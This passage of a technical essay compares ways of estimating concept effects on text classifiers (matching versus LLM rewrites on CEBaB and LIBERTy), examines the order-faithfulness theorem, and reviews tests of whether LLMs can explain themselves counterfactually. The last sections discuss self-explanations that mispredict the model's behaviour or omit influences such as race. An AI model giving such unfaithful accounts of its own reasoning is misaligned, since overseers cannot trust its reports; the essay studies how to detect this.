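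The test on CEBaB measures more than mimicry of the human edits, because the error depends only on the explained model's outputs, not on the wording. A rewrite that shares no phrase with the human edit gets a perfect score if it moves the output by the same amount. An edited review is also a reasonable way to estimate how the model would have rated the review with one aspect changed and everything else left alone. In CEBaB's causal graph, no aspect influences another, so the effect of changing one aspect alone is also its total effect. In LIBERTy's graphs, changing one concept can change others, and the rewriter has to predict those changes without knowing the simulation's equations. The matches come from the simulation, so their concepts already vary together according to those equations.

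Three features of the experiment may have widened the gap. First, Toker and colleagues averaged over three matches but describe no such averaging for the rewrites. On CEBaB this would not have been enough to put matching ahead. Second, GPT-4o wrote both the references and the candidate matches, while Gemini wrote the rewrites, so any effect of GPT-4o's style on the explained model is present in the matches and may be partly lost in the rewrites. Third, the instruction they chose for Gemini had a higher error than the one called Fix All. Using Fix All would not have closed the gap, since its error for the three trained models on the CVs was 0.54, compared with 0.40 for Approx. Despite its name, the Fix All prompt as printed doesn't tell Gemini to keep the other concepts as they are. It lists them and adds that some may need adjusting, so the comparison of instructions is poor evidence about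 whether a rewriter should hold mediators fixed.

Having people edit LIBERTy's texts and scoring their edits against the simulated references would directly test the imitation account. If the human edits scored as badly as Gemini's, the problem would be editing itself, and if they scored much better, it would be Gemini.

### Whether a simulation can decide between methods

LIBERTy may have its own bias, since people wrote neither the texts nor the causal processes behind them. Toker and colleagues argue that the simulation need not resemble real hiring, because an explanation has to be faithful only to the model it explains. They add that language models write a growing share of real texts, so synthetic inputs are becoming realistic.

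The reply defends the reference effects convincingly, because they are exact within the simulation, and nobody can claim that for a human edit. It defends the ranking of methods less convincingly, because a method's accuracy depends on the process that generated the texts as well as on the model. Gemini's general knowledge about degrees and careers doesn't fit LIBERTy's equations, but it could be an advantage on real CVs.

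The simulation also avoids hidden confounding, one of the main weaknesses of matching. The program draws the persona and the template independently of the concepts, so no unrecorded trait of the writer influences both a concept and the text. Real data may contain such traits. If cheerful diners get friendlier service, for example, reviews that report friendlier service than the original but match it on food, ambiance and noise will come from more cheerful people. A rewrite of the original review keeps the original diner's mood. The case for rewriting is therefore stronger when there is more hidden confounding, and LIBERTy contains none.

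A company choosing a method for its own screening model has to consider which of the two situations its data resemble, not just which benchmark has the better references. Long texts, concepts that strongly influence each other and a rich set of labels favor matching, while short texts, independent concepts and unrecorded differences between writers favor rewriting.

### What the order-faithfulness theorem assumes

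Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximated counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of concept changes. The order-faithfulness of 0.49 on LIBERTy seems to contradict this theorem.

The proof is short. It starts from the definition of an approximated counterfactual x̃ given earlier:

f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

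The expected output for the approximated texts therefore equals the expected output under the intervention, and the difference between two such expectations equals the average concept effect. An estimate that equals the true average effect in expectation must also rank the effects correctly in expectation.

The argument depends entirely on the assumption that E[ε] is zero, which fails when the mistakes in generated texts tend in one direction. Suppose a master's degree raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30 on average, of which 0.12 comes from the better jobs that follow. A professional certificate raises it by 0.22 and changes nothing else. If a rewriter adds the degree but leaves the work history alone, the estimates will be 0.18 for the degree and 0.22 for the certificate, which puts them in the wrong order. Rewriting more CVs won't help, because every rewrite misses the same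 part of the effect.

If the two estimates are off by b₁ and b₂ on average, the expected difference between them is the true difference plus b₁ − b₂. In the example, that is 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04. The zero-mean assumption is stricter than necessary, because the estimates also have the right order on average if their biases are equal or the true effects are far enough apart.

Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may change a mediator more or less often than it would actually change. They asked GPT-4 to weaken a patient's cough in a message to a doctor, and their prompt said that coughing could affect the patient's sore throat. By their account, one of the two rewrites they print left the sore throat unchanged and the other changed it. The share of rewrites that change it depends on GPT-4 rather than on how often sore throats actually follow coughs. They suggest reweighting the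 rewrites by the true probability of a change, but this requires knowing that probability.

The theorem is also about averages, and about outputs that are a single number. Errors that cancel over a thousand applicants can still put the effects in the wrong order for each applicant. The score of 0.49 therefore does not contradict the theorem, because Toker and colleagues compute it case by case. The rankings over whole datasets are closer to what the theorem describes. On the medical posts, the rankings based on generated texts had only 48% of the pairs right. Averaging should have removed much of any zero-mean error, so this suggests that Gemini's errors there did not average zero.

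The theorem also gives no reason to prefer generated texts to matches. According to its second half, "non-causal" methods, defined as those that use only the observed texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept in question, can fail. Matching with a general-purpose encoder fits that definition, but it also counts as an approximated-counterfactual method if its errors average to zero. The assumption about the errors therefore separates the two halves of the theorem, and it may hold for a method on one dataset and fail on another.

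### Asking the model to explain itself

One can ask a language model directly what would have changed its answer, rather than use an outside method to find out. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. The tasks included loan and medical treatment decisions, predicting a person's income from census data, classifying the sentiment of texts and solving school mathematics problems.

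In this test, the model answers a question, rewrites the question so that its answer would become a given alternative, and then answers the rewritten question. For example, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it was given the revised problem as a new question, it answered 26.

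Most of the models nearly always produced a rewritten question. How often that question led to the intended answer varied widely by task. On the mathematics problems, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases for most models. The rate rose considerably when the earlier exchange remained in the conversation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the models' reasoning, since the earlier exchange should be irrelevant to the answer. A simpler possibility is that the model repeats the target number, which is still in the conversation. Either way, anyone who checks a model's explanation of itself should start a new conversation.

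A model that fails this test has wrongly predicted its own behavior, but passing shows much less about the influence of any particular concept. Suppose a screening model rejects a woman's CV, then rewrites it to be accepted by making her a man with a doctorate and ten more years of experience. The model may well accept the new CV, but that wouldn't show whether her gender mattered. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues partly address this with a second prompt, which asks the model to name the parts of the text that led to its answer and then alter only those. Their questions about loans and treatment can't show whether models conceal the influence of demographic traits, because every person in them is a white woman of twenty.

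Testing a self-explanation against concept effects requires a different design. The researcher asks the model which concepts influenced its answer and how strongly, changes each concept in turn, and compares the model's ranking with the measured effects. LIBERTy's pairs would work for this. For instance, GPT-4o's predictions about the simulated nurses respond more to race than to gender or age. A plausible explanation from GPT-4o that attributed those predictions to age and gender but left out race would therefore fail the test.

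The models that explained and the models that wrote counterfactuals in these studies all date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may well revise a mathematics problem correctly, but they would be no better at guessing LIBERTy's equations unless their prompts included the causal graph and enough example texts to work out how strongly one concept influences another.
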